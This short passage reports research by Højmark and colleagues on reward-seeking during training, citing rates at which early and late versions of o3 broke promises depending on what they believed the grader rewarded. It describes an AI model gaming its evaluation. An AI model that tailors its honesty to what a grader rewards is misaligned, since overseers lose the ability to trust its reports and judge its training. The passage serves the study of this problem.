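Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking throughout training, not only in the finished model. In their experiment, for example, the early version of o3 broke its promise in 24% of attempts when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and the late version did so in 9%. A developer who ran only this half of the experiment would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.
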